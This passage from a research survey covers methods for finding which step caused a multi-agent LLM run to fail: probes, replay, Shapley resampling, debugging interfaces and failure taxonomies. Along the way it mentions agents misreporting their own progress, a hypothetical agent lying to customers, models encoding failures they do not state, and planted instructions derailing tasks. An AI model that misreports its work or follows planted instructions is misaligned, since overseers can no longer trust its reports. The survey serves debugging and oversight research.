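5. On a new log, score every step and choose the one with the highest score.

On short logs, the probes found the failing step 37–48% of the time, while the best prompting method for each model found it 11–24% of the time. On long logs, the probes found it 18–29% of the time and prompting 4–18%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap and conclude that the models encode much more about the failure than they put into words.

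The researchers also tried to close the gap with an intervention called grafting, which uses two sets of attention heads. "Locator" heads are those whose attention most often fell on the annotated step in the training logs, while "writer" heads contribute most to the step number the model gives as its answer. On a new log, the researchers take a vote among the locators to choose a step, then add a signal for that step to the writers' output. Grafting beat prompting on step accuracy for every model and both kinds of log, but it was sometimes worse at identifying the responsible agent. The step results show that the model's attention contains a usable signal. But because the researchers add the chosen step to the output themselves, that signal may never have served as the model's own judgement about the failure.

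### Labels and position

The probes were trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, so they could learn what these three experts tended to mark. This gave them an advantage over the prompted models, which had only a description of the task.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this advantage is large. It compares prompting with trained methods on two other datasets, AFTraj-2K and Who&When Pro (a larger successor to Who&When). Prompting GPT-5.6 Luna step by step reached 54% on AFTraj-2K and 64% on Who&When Pro. ASCon, a trained method that doesn't use a model's internal signals, reached 83% on both after training on examples from the dataset it was tested on. The paper's own method, also called ReCast, uses activations and scored 84% and 91% with the same training examples. So nearly all of the gain over prompting was available without activations on AFTraj-2K,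 and most of it was on Who&When Pro.

ReCast also gives some evidence that activations contain useful information. Jin and colleagues found little separation between the unprocessed last-layer activations of failing steps and those of other steps. They then trained a small network on activations from a separate collection of 1,496 failed runs, and it found the right step in 45% of Who&When's short logs and 33% of its long ones. The signal carried over to another dataset, so it can't just reflect the habits of Who&When's experts. But the result doesn't show whether the network detected mistakes or something that tends to accompany them, such as the step's position in the run.

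Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always blaming the last step was right 67–96% of the time in the failures they examined. Most of these were runs in which an agent gave up, and the labelling convention places such failures at the end. On failures where a replay could confirm the responsible step, the same rule did little better than chance.

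No one has shown that Who&When's labels follow the same pattern. Jin and colleagues report that always naming the first step is right for 16% of its short logs and 2% of its long ones, no better than a random guess. But a probe could learn a subtler rule, such as choosing the third or fourth step or the web-browsing agent's first turn, because activations usually reveal a token's position and the kind of text around it.

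Naagarajan and Streif propose a check that needs only the positions of the labelled steps. It scores three rules, which always choose the first, middle or last step, and picks the most accurate one on half of the logs. It then subtracts that rule's accuracy on the other half from the accuracy of the method under test. Zheng and colleagues don't report this comparison. Training the same probe on only a step's number and its agent's name would be a stricter test, because it would also catch subtler rules.

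The choice of layer could also matter. A model with 28 layers gives 56 probes, and Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they chose the one they report. If all 56 were right 15% of the time and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 30% on 28 logs by luck. Real probes from neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the effect would be smaller. Selecting the probe on separate logs would remove it. The results show that a trained probe is a better detector than a small prompted model, but they don't yet show that the small model itself works out which step failed.

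### Changing a step and running the agent again

Replaying a run with a suspected step changed tests that step directly, provided the replay starts from the same situation as the original run. Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, which records every request to a model or tool along with the response. To replay a run, it restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded responses, checking that each new request matches the old one. It makes the change at the chosen step, and from then on the models and tools respond live.

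If a developer restarts the whole task with some advice and it succeeds, the advice may have helped, or the agents may just have made luckier choices early on. Replaying the failed run with one targeted change avoids this confusion. Across 536 failures, restarting the task repaired at most 6.9% (37) within three attempts, even when the agents reflected on their answer or a critic advised them. One targeted change during a replay repaired 20.2% (108). The remaining 80% may have had several causes, or the change may have been the wrong one, so a failed repair doesn't rule out the step as a cause.

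Labels can also come from altered runs. *AgenTracer* (2025) corrects steps in a failed run until it succeeds, and inserts faults into a successful run to make it fail. If the run then fails, the inserted fault is by definition the decisive error. *AgenTracer* produced more than 2,000 labelled runs this way from six multi-agent systems and used them to train a model with 8 billion weights. According to Jin and colleagues, the model's published accuracy on Who&When is 37% for short logs and 21% for long ones.

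This saves many hours of expert work, but chance can produce wrong labels. If an agent fails 30% of the time from a certain point whatever happens there, a harmless change followed by a single rerun would appear to cause a failure 30% of the time. Inserted faults may also be easier to spot than agents' own mistakes. Similarly, models often ignored handwritten sentences inserted into their reasoning.

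*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) applies the same idea to faults in the surrounding software. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, has 275 runs across five systems, covering ten types of fault (such as corrupted tool results, long delays and messages sent to the wrong agent) as well as runs without any fault. The researchers insert the faults and remove all traces of doing so before asking for a diagnosis. The correct answer is often a tool or a connection, and the agents may not have made any mistakes.

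### Resampling every step

Like *Project Ariadne*, *Causal Agent Replay* treats a run as a structural causal model. Its variables are the state sₖ, the action aₖ, the tool's result oₖ and an outcome score y between 0 and 1. The basic intervention is to let the same model choose again at each step in turn, much as Bogdan and colleagues resampled sentences, and to calculate how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval. This doesn't require a correct action to replace the original. A developer can also force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the context or swap the model.

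The earlier airline example assumed that 20% of runs fail when restarted from the point where the agent opens the fare rules. Resampling step 3 therefore lowers the failure rate from 100% in the original run to 20%. Resampling step 1 or 2 lowers it just as much, because the agent again gets another chance to read the fare rules correctly. We therefore can't tell the three steps apart by the size of the effect.

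The method selects the "point of commitment", the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero. This is step 3 if no later step has a detectable effect. The method works in clear-cut cases, but the result can depend on how many times the developer reruns the agent. If 5% of reruns from step 7 avoid the booking, 20 reruns will contain about one success, too few to distinguish from zero. Two hundred reruns will contain about ten, which is enough, so the point of commitment moves from step 3 to step 7 although the agent hasn't changed. Requiring a minimum effect, such as 20 percentage points, would prevent this.

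Some failures occur only when two mistakes combine, such as a wrong figure and a check that misses it. For these, *Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over different combinations of other steps. It keeps a set S of steps at their original actions, resamples the rest, and defines v(S) as the resulting probability of failure.

The paper's test case is an artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Its figures imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. With both resampled, the run fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. With one kept at its original mistake it fails 30% of the time, and with both kept it always fails. The Shapley value of each step is therefore

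½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

The two values add up to 0.91, the full difference between 1 and 0.09. Resampling one step at a time, with the other kept wrong, would give 0.70 for each and count part of the effect twice. The method's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step.

So far the published numbers come only from artificial models of this kind, where the researcher knows the right answer in advance. They show that the calculation works, but they don't measure how well it would locate a mistake in a real log with hundreds of steps. Tools with lasting effects also have to be simulated.

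### Scoring a diagnosis by its effect

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to evaluate models that diagnose failed runs. Its test environment, OpsWorld, imitates the back office of an online shop, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks the final state of the database, and the environment can return exactly to any earlier point.

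The model under test reads a complete failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The environment goes back to just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue alone, five times. The model can't send the agent any advice. Canale and Soulis then repeat the procedure with the agent's original action as a placebo, and score the diagnosis by the difference:

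causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

An agent may recover simply because it gets another chance. The placebo tests for this by restarting runs from a random step with the original action, and 27.7% of those continuations succeeded.

The evaluation covered thirteen models and 62 failed runs that averaged 66 steps. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1, but the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, which lowered the smallest Claude model's score by 15 points. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures weren't repaired by any model, perhaps because changing one action wasn't enough.

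The scores for individual diagnoses are noisy because each rests on five continuations with the new action and five with the old one. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Most models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of the five continuations, compared with one with the old action. Claude Fable 5.1 made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised the number of successes from zero to three. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, which lowered the number from three to zero.

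A step's position was less useful here than in hand-labelled data. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. They also measured how often each model chose the same step as most of the others. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, with 87% agreement, but only eighth on repair, so a model can agree with the consensus about where a run went wrong without proposing the most effective correction.

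In a second test, models watched runs as they happened and could replace one action before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points on this test, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed the same failures afterwards. It often intervened early by making the agent read something, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference between their two scores.

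All of this comes from one simulated shop, and one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis also kept only failures that recurred in at least two of three new attempts and seldom disappeared after a restart. This makes the effect of a repair easier to measure, but it leaves out failures that happen only occasionally, which may be the hardest for a developer to explain.

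### Different definitions, different steps

These methods answer different questions, and the airline run shows how far apart the answers can be:

| Definition of the responsible step | Step in the airline run |
|---|---|
| earliest mistake whose correction saves the run (Zhang and colleagues) | 3, the misread fee |
| earliest point at which failure is inevitable (Chen and colleagues) | 7, the booking |
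| inserted fault (*AgenTracer*, *When Agentic Executions Fail*) | wherever the researcher put it |
| step where one new action repairs the run (Canale and Soulis) | 3, 7 or a step between them |

The agent could still have reopened the fare rules and noticed the fee before it called the booking tool. Chen and colleagues formally define failure as "inevitable" when every possible continuation fails, and only step 7 meets that definition. But the steps they labelled as responsible in Magentic-One and SWE-Agent runs cluster near the start, often in the first plan. A poor plan seldom makes success impossible, so their annotators may have looked for something closer to the earliest mistake.

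An inserted fault could come before any step the agent got wrong. If a researcher had altered the reservation system to report the more expensive type of ticket at step 2, the agent would have been right to note a €20 fee at step 3, and the rest of the run would look the same. The label would be step 2, and the tool would be at fault.

The best step to repair depends on the agent's habits. Having the agent reopen the fare rules at step 3 addresses the original error, but an agent that misread the page once may misread it again. Replacing the booking call at step 7 with another look at the rules might work more often, since the agent would see the €120 fee just after quoting €70. Canale and Soulis accept either step as an answer, and acknowledge that the step where an intervention works isn't always the root cause.

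The choice of definition can change which agent is responsible, as well as which step. Suppose one agent misreads the fare rules, a second makes bookings, and a third is responsible for checking every fee against the ticket type. If the checker approves the €20 fee, the agent that misread the rules is still at fault under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because they add a rule that a mistake remains recoverable while another agent is responsible for catching it. A developer might do well to fix both agents, but a benchmark with one correct answer would count one of these diagnoses as wrong. Accuracy on Who&When and TraceElephant therefore measures slightly different skills, even where the systems and questions overlap.

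Sometimes no single step made the run fail. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures on tasks from τ-bench, the family of tests that includes τ-Bench Airline, and looked for the first change to the database after which the correct result could no longer be reached. They found one in only 66 cases, or 11%. The proportion was nearly 40% for airline tasks and about 2% for retail tasks. In the other failures, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task could still have been completed, so those runs failed because of something the agent didn't do.

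## What tools let people inspect and debug agents?

Automatic methods still identify the wrong step in many failed runs, and some runs fail without any single faulty step, so developers often have to read the log themselves. The developers Epperson and colleagues interviewed saved all their agents' output in one long text file and read it after the run ended. Researchers have built interfaces to replace that file. Some display a single chain of thought or run, and others align several runs of the same task. A few also let the user stop a run, change a message and continue from there to test an explanation.

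### Viewing one chain of thought

Reading a hundred chains of thought at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes, and two readers may summarise them differently. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, draw the chains on a two-dimensional map instead. Their method works on multiple-choice questions:

1. Split each chain into thoughts, usually sentences. The state sᵢ is the question plus the first i thoughts.
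2. At each state, calculate the probability that the model gives to each answer option cⱼ.
3. Turn each probability into a distance, d(sᵢ, cⱼ) = p(cⱼ | sᵢ)^(−1/|cⱼ|), where |cⱼ| is the number of tokens in the option. The exponent keeps long options from seeming far away just because they contain more tokens.
4. Divide the distances by their total so that they sum to 1, and list the correct option first, so that states from different questions fit on the same map.
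5. Reduce each list of distances to two coordinates with t-SNE, an algorithm that places points close together if their lists are similar.

Suppose a question has four one-token options and the model currently gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05. The distances are 2, 4, 5 and 20, which step 4 rescales to 0.06, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.65. The state is closest to the first option, which is the correct one. The finished map shows chains that ended correctly in blue and the others in red, with darker shading where more states fall. A series of maps, one for each fifth of the chain, shows how the states move towards the answers.

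A position on the map reflects how the model rates the answers, not what its sentences mean. Thoughts from two unrelated questions appear in the same place if the model has the same preferences among the options. t-SNE also preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances, so the distance between two clusters on the map means little. Zhou and colleagues calculate most of their statistics from the original distances, but they calculate "speed", a measure of how directly a chain travels to its endpoint, from positions on the map. They report that other projection methods gave similar pictures.

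Their measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the normalised distances, has a different problem. Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread, and it normally describes uncertainty when the numbers are probabilities. For the state above, the entropy of the distances is 1.02. If the model gave the first option 97% and the others 1% each, it would be 1.12, so a nearly certain model scores as more uncertain than one that gives its top option only 50%. This happens because the three rejected options are all equally far away. Zhou and colleagues found that uncertainty tended to rise as the reasoning went on, and they interpret this as exploration, but the formula may explain part of the rise.

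They tested the method on 50 problems from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice math questions, using Llama models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Larger models' states gathered around the correct answer sooner. Within each model, chains that ended in a wrong answer tended to settle early, sometimes after only 20–40% of their length, while correct chains settled in the last fifth. A developer could treat early settling as a warning sign, but it wouldn't explain what went wrong.

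Making the map requires access to the model's probabilities and a separate pass through the network for each option at each thought. With five options, a chain of 144 sentences takes 720 passes. Most agent tasks also have no fixed list of answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest having a language model invent plausible wrong answers, but warn that these may be too easy to rule out. They did not test whether the maps help people understand a model.

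ReTrace is a tool for exploring the long chains that reasoning models write. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as summarising a chain through several complementary views based on the chain's phases. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds that it can reveal patterns such as overthinking or giving up on a task early. Such a summary can show that a model checked its answer five times, but resampling is needed to find out whether a sixth check could have changed the answer.

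### Viewing one agent run

An agent's log mixes reasoning, tool calls and results, so most log viewers first organise these into some structure. Sajadi and colleagues describe AgentLens as grouping an agent's events into behaviours and sub-behaviours. Their own tool, TraceView, keeps every step visible and emphasises how the steps are connected.

TraceView displays the runs of agents that repair software. It divides each step into a thought, an action and a result, and draws these as the nodes of a graph. Users first assign each action to a category, such as searching the code or running tests. They then label the links between nodes, choosing from twelve relations. For example, the link from a test result to the agent's next thought is "informative" if the thought uses a failure to plan a fix, and a "misinterpretation" if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from the result. Users can filter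 the graph, for instance to show only repetitions, and can click on a node to read the original text.

Labelling takes a lot of work. Sajadi and colleagues cite a study by Bouzenia and Pradel, who labelled 14,000 such links in 120 runs and spent months on the first round alone. TraceView makes the labels easier to create and reuse, but a developer who wants to fix one bug quickly is unlikely to label a whole run first.

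The links also connect only nodes in the same step or in neighbouring steps. In the invented airline run, a user could mark the agent's reading of the fare rules in step 3 as a misinterpretation. But the agent used the wrong fee in a sum in step 5, after searching for flights, and TraceView has no direct link from the €20 note in step 3 to that sum. The graph would show where the mistake occurred but not how it affected the booking.

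Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, began by interviewing eight people who build multi-agent systems. These people usually tried to reconstruct the agents' overall plan before they looked for a specific failure, and several took notes or reorganised the log to do so. The tool that Sheng and colleagues built, also called DiLLS, does this reorganising for them. It uses three levels from activity theory, a psychological theory of human behaviour:

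- **Activity** is the whole task. A table lists each plan the agents made, the actions in it, whether each action succeeded, and why the orchestrator replaced one plan with another.
- **Actions** are the items in a plan, such as reading a document. For each one, DiLLS lists what the agents did and summarises the results.
- **Operations** are the concrete steps of a single agent, shown with the original log.

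A developer can start with the table, notice an action that failed or that the agents never started, and open the log only at that point. This should help catch failures that are easy to miss in a chronological log, such as a planned action that the agents skipped.

DiLLS uses language models for much of its summary. It prompts the system to report on its own plans and progress, and summarises the operations afterwards. The table therefore partly contains the agents' assessment of their own work, which can be misleading. In the user study, one developer saw that the agents had recorded progress under a new plan, although they had only found the same article's web address as under the old plan. The mismatch led her to open the details, where she found a possible fault. She concluded that the agents weren't taking their earlier findings into account when they judged their progress.

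### Comparing several runs

The same agent can succeed at a task on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Comparing the two logs might reveal why, but the agents may have used different tools in a different order, so the messages don't line up. InconLens, the tool that Yan and colleagues built, aligns runs by what the agents found out. Each "information node" is a milestone, such as knowing the exchange rate between the yen and the dollar, and it doesn't matter whether the agents got the rate from a website or a program. The procedure has four steps:

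1. Extract the orchestrator's messages, since these give the clearest record of what the team is trying to do.
2. Convert each message into an embedding, and cut the run wherever two neighbouring messages differ in meaning by more than a set amount.
3. Have a language model summarise each piece, and merge summaries that mean the same thing.
4. Let the developer rename, split, merge or delete the resulting milestones.

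A language model then judges which milestones each run reached. InconLens draws the runs as bands flowing from one milestone to the next. Green bands mark success, red bands failure, and orange bands failure from which the agents recovered. The thicker the band, the more runs took that path. Clicking a band shows the actions behind it, one row per run, and from there the user can go to the original log.

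One developer used InconLens to examine five runs in which Magentic-One, the five-agent team described earlier, had to rebalance an investment portfolio. This meant reading the current holdings from a file, finding share prices and an exchange rate, and writing a program that listed what to buy and sell. None of the runs finished the task, but they failed at different points. In some, the agent that handles files couldn't find the right file path. In others, the web agent kept returning to the same sites, which eventually showed it a reCAPTCHA, a test designed to block automated visitors. In the runs that got further, the team had stopped browsing and written a script to fetch the prices.

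The developer proposed that the orchestrator should detect repeated, fruitless visits to a site and change its approach sooner. The proposal is sensible, but the comparison can't show that it would work, because the runs that switched to scripts may have differed in other ways, and even they didn't complete the task. Yan and colleagues introduce InconLens as a way to find out why an agent succeeds in one run and fails in another, but their only case contains no successful run. Testing the proposal would require returning to a run that got stuck, making the orchestrator change its approach, and letting the run continue.

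### Stopping, editing and replaying a run

Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, which makes such a test possible. Before designing it, they interviewed five developers at Microsoft who had experience with AutoGen, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems. The developers found it tiring to read long conversations, which had 50 to more than 100 messages for a single task. Their agents typically made a reasonable plan, carried out the first few steps and then got stuck. The developers wanted to go back to the last good point and try again, but they had to restart the whole task after every change. Four of them complained that this made it slow to try new prompts or tools, and by chance the original error might not come back.

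In AGDebugger, the agents' messages wait in a queue. The user can let the queue run, pause it or release one message at a time, and can send a new message to one agent or to all of them. Before an agent processes a message, AGDebugger saves a checkpoint, a copy of each agent's state. There may be little to save for an agent that only executes code, but the web agent's state includes the address of the current page and how far down the agent has scrolled.

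To go back, the user selects an earlier message and resends it, either unchanged or edited. AGDebugger restores the checkpoint from just before that message and starts a new session, keeping the old one available. An overview shows each session as a column of small rectangles, one per message, coloured by sender, recipient or type. A dash marks the reset, and the messages before it, which both sessions share, appear faded. A tick or a cross shows whether the session ended in the right answer. The user can compare the columns side by side to see whether an edit changed what the agents did.

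The checkpoints are approximate because they leave out programs running inside a web page and the state of the website itself, which the developer usually can't access. Epperson and colleagues consider this good enough because the agents look at the page again before they continue. Approximate restoration is reasonable for exploring ideas, but it weakens exact comparisons between the old session and the new one.

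### A baseball question in 71 messages

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. One asks how many at bats the New York Yankees baseball player with the most walks had in the 1977 regular season. A person could find the team's batting table online, sort it by walks and read the answer, 519, from the top row. Magentic-One exchanged 71 messages and answered incorrectly, and Epperson and colleagues report that it consistently failed on this question.

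In the first part of the study, six people tried to explain why this run and a second one, about the birthplaces of US presidents, had failed. Each person had 15 minutes per run. They used AGDebugger for one run and, for the other, a reduced version that showed the messages but had no resets or overview. They knew the correct answers and had to describe the errors and suggest fixes.

They described four main errors in the baseball run. For example, the web agent reached the right page but misread the table. The orchestrator had asked it for the player and the at bats without telling it to sort the table first. The agents also tended to fall back on the statistics of a famous player from that Yankees team. These errors may well be connected, since an agent that can't find the highest number in a long unsorted table might answer with a familiar name instead.

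Participants spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. Epperson and colleagues judged the error descriptions equally good with both versions, so resets and the overview didn't produce better diagnoses in the time available. Five of the six people still preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit messages and see what happened. Sheng and colleagues would probably have expected this result, because they consider AGDebugger most useful after a developer has found the failure.

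In the second part, eight new participants received the list of errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the two runs to the right answer. They edited messages 24 times in total. Epperson and colleagues sort the edits into three types, with these examples from the baseball run:

- **More specific instructions (14 edits).** One participant rewrote the orchestrator's request so that the web agent would sort the batting table by walks and report the at bats in the first row.
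- **Simpler instructions (5 edits).** Another edit cut the request down to finding the player, leaving the at bats for later.
- **A different plan (5 edits).** A third edit added a hint to the original question that a Python library might be able to look up old baseball statistics.

Each type of edit tests a different explanation. If the agents succeed after the first edit, the web agent can use the table when it gets a clear instruction, so the developer should work on the orchestrator's instructions. If they succeed only with the Python library, the web agent more likely has trouble using the website.

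Two of the eight participants got the right answer, both after editing messages near the start of the conversation. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table first. Epperson and colleagues suggest that edits near the end have less influence because the model still reads everything the agents have already said. One frustrated participant resorted to capital letters to stop an agent from summarising a whole page. Other edits failed because they asked the web agent to visit three sites in a row, although it could handle only one task per instruction.

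Even a successful edit repairs only one run. The next time someone asks a similar question, the orchestrator may give the same vague instruction. For a lasting repair, the developer would have to change the orchestrator's prompt or the web agent's tools and then test the change on other questions. AGDebugger lets users change prompts and models, but none of the eight participants did so. They seemed worried about breaking agents they didn't fully understand.

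### AgentStepper and XAgen

Two of the developers interviewed for AGDebugger asked for breakpoints, chosen places where a program pauses so that a developer can inspect it. AgentStepper, a more recent tool, provides them for agents that develop software. Yan and colleagues say it presents a run as a structured conversation that developers can go through step by step to find bugs in the program that controls the agent.

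Such bugs are easy to mistake for the model's errors. Suppose the scaffold in the airline run had cut the fare page short, so that the model saw only the €20 fee for the more expensive ticket. Editing the agent's note to €120 would fix that run, but the scaffold would cut the page short again for the next customer. A developer who paused the program between the tool and the model would see that the tool had returned the full page and the scaffold had shortened it.

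*XAgen* argues for tools that serve people other than developers. The AGDebugger study suggests why this is difficult. Its participants all had experience with language models but still found it hard to steer agents without knowing how each one handled instructions. An airline's fare expert would spot the €20 at once, but might not know which message to change or how to word it.

### What the user studies measured

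| Study | Participants and task | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epperson and colleagues, part 1 | 6 people explain two failed runs, 15 minutes each | AGDebugger without resets or overview | equally good descriptions; 5 of 6 prefer the full version |
| Epperson and colleagues, part 2 | 8 people try to repair one run in 30 minutes | none | 2 of 8 get the right answer; resets rated 4.9 out of 5 |
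| Sheng and colleagues | 12 developers find failures in two runs, 20 minutes each | chronological log | 3.67 failures reported with DiLLS, 2.25 without; confidence 4.50 and 3.42 out of 5 |
| Sajadi and colleagues | 5 researchers label and explore a repair run | none | median of 5 out of 5 for efficiency relative to raw logs |
| Yan and colleagues | 5 experts complete five tasks on the portfolio runs | none | average workload ratings of 2.2 to 2.8 out of 7 |

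None of these studies compared participants' diagnoses with an independently established cause. The first part of the AGDebugger study comes closest, because Epperson and colleagues judged the quality of the error descriptions, although they don't explain how. The second part has an objective measure, the right answer, but its participants already had a list of the errors, so it tested repair more than diagnosis.

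Sheng and colleagues had the largest sample. They used four runs in which Magentic-One had failed on GAIA questions, and made the comparison fair by balancing which runs the developers saw with DiLLS and which with the plain log. With DiLLS, developers reported more failures, especially faulty plans and skipped actions, and felt more confident. Both differences were statistically significant. Developers also found the work less demanding with DiLLS. But Sheng and colleagues had no correct answers to check the reports against, so some of the additional failures may have been false alarms. Developers had to point to evidence for each failure, which makes false alarms less likely but doesn't rule them out.

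The developers also agreed more often when they used DiLLS. Three people examined each run with each tool, and all three reported the same failure in 58% of cases with DiLLS, compared with 20% with the log. This agreement is less encouraging than if they had reached it independently, because DiLLS had marked certain actions as failed. People who see the same mark will tend to report the same failure whether or not the mark is right. The marks could also explain the developers' higher confidence.

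The smaller studies measured opinions. The researchers who tried TraceView rated it as more efficient than raw logs, but they didn't diagnose a comparable run from raw logs. Their ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5, and they asked for short summaries in place of node names like "T0". Yan and colleagues conclude that InconLens helps developers find divergences more efficiently, but the experts in their study used no other tool, and the instructions for each task named the view to use. The low workload ratings show that the experts could follow the workflow but don't show whether they found the right cause.

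### What an interface can't show

An interface can display only what the log contains. In the portfolio runs, the developer found the reCAPTCHA because the web agent's log recorded it. If the log had contained only the messages between agents, the web agent would have appeared to repeat itself for no reason. AGDebugger also displays each agent's private notes, which the other agents never receive. A user who forgets this might think the orchestrator ignored notes it never received.

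Resets don't undo what an agent has done in the outside world. Epperson and colleagues give the example of an email, which nobody can unsend. In the airline run, a developer might go back to step 3 after the agent has made the booking, correct the fee and let the agent continue. The agent's context would still contain the Friday reservation from step 2, but the airline's database would already list a Sunday flight. The replay would start from a situation that never existed in the original run. Even with a simulated booking system, the developer would have to restore its data to avoid this.

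Summaries can introduce errors. If the model that checks milestones in InconLens wrongly marks a run as never having found the exchange rate, the band for that run turns red and the developer may investigate a failure that didn't happen. Yan and colleagues suggest having the model judge each milestone several times and taking a vote. Voting reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Both InconLens and DiLLS keep the original log one or two clicks away, but users may not check it, because they use these tools to avoid reading the whole log.

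Finally, a repair can appear to work by chance, because every edit in AGDebugger also gives the agents another attempt. If the agents would succeed in 20% of reruns from a certain point without any change, a user who tries five useless edits there has a 67% chance of seeing at least one success, and will probably credit the last edit. Luck is a less likely explanation for the two successes in the study, because the baseball team failed consistently, but it is still possible. If the unaided success rate were 5% and each of the 24 edits led to a complete new run, two or more successes would occur about a third of the time.

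Epperson and colleagues recommend running the same edit several times to see whether the result is consistent. The unedited message also needs to be rerun several times, as in the placebo test that Canale and Soulis used. AGDebugger already has a button for resending a message unchanged, so the user could rerun the original message as many times as the edited one and count the successes for each.

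## What can be learned from reading many agent logs?

A developer who replays a failed run may find out why that run failed, but not how often her agent fails in the same way. To learn that, she has to read many logs and count the similar failures. Reading many logs can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. An LLM judge usually does most of the reading, so its mistakes end up in the counts.

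### From logs to counts

An analysis of many logs usually has five stages:

1. Collect the runs, either all of them or a random sample.
2. Read some of them and write a rubric that describes each behaviour of interest.
3. Have an LLM judge apply the rubric to every log and quote the passage that supports each label.
4. Have people label some of the same logs without seeing the judge's labels, and compare the two.
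5. Count the labels and compare groups of runs, such as failed and successful ones or two versions of the agent.

The sample size limits what the developer can find. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, a random sample of 100 logs has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. The developer would find failures faster by searching for logs with error messages, but the share of failures among those logs is a poor estimate of the share among all runs.

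The rubric's wording matters as much as the sample. The invented airline run would count under a rubric for "quotes a wrong price". A rubric for "quotes a price without checking it against the ticket type" would give a higher count, because it would also include agents that guessed correctly.

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, supports most of this work. The user loads a set of logs and describes a behaviour in ordinary language. A language model then reads each log and returns the passages that seem to match, with links to the original text. Docent can group similar matches, which helps a user who doesn't yet know what behaviours to expect. The user can then refine the description into a rubric and apply it to every log, as Chaduvula and colleagues did with their six rubrics. The labels are still a language model's judgements, so stage 4 remains necessary.

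### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

Some researchers have written rubrics meant for general use. The best known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build categories from patterns in the material rather than fixing them in advance. In an early version of the study, expert annotators examined five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the dataset later grew to more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks.

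The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories. The shares below come from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and the examples from the list in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026):

| Category | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| specification | 42% | ignoring the task's instructions, repeating steps without progress, losing track of the conversation |
| misalignment between agents | 37% | failing to ask for clarification, withholding information, acting against one's own stated reasoning |
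| verification | 21% | stopping too early, checking the result incompletely or wrongly |

Cemri and colleagues report high agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 between human annotators and 0.77 between an LLM judge and the human labels. The annotators had discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions together, so the 0.88 shows that people can learn to apply the categories consistently, but not that a newcomer would arrive at the same ones.

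The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of the recorded failures rather than of runs, which can each contain several kinds of failure. The categories also describe symptoms rather than causes. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for agents, links "task derailment" both to attackers' planted instructions and to hallucination, where a model makes something up. A developer who counts 50 derailments still has to find out what caused them.

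Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't remove all these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. They also tried clearer roles and better coordination, but these weren't enough. This suggests that the failures are hard to fix by reorganising the team, but not how many would remain with a stronger model. To find that out, someone would have to run the same teams with newer models and count the failures again.

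A taxonomy also depends on the systems and runs it was built from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context, and notes that three MAST modes (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) have no counterpart among them because these modes presuppose a shared process. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds its taxonomy only from runs with wrong answers. This is a sensible way to collect failures, but a behaviour found in most failed runs may be just as common in successful ones.

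### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose a developer has 10,000 logs and wants to find runs in which the agent lied to a customer. The agent lied in 1% of them. Her judge flags 95% of the runs with a lie (95% sensitivity) and clears 95% of the runs without one (95% specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| lie | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| no lie | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

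Only 95 of the 590 flagged runs (16%) contain a lie. The judge classifies 95% of all runs correctly, but honest runs are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. Reporting that the agent lied in 5.9% of runs would overstate the rate of lying almost sixfold.

The developer can correct the total if she knows the judge's error rates:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

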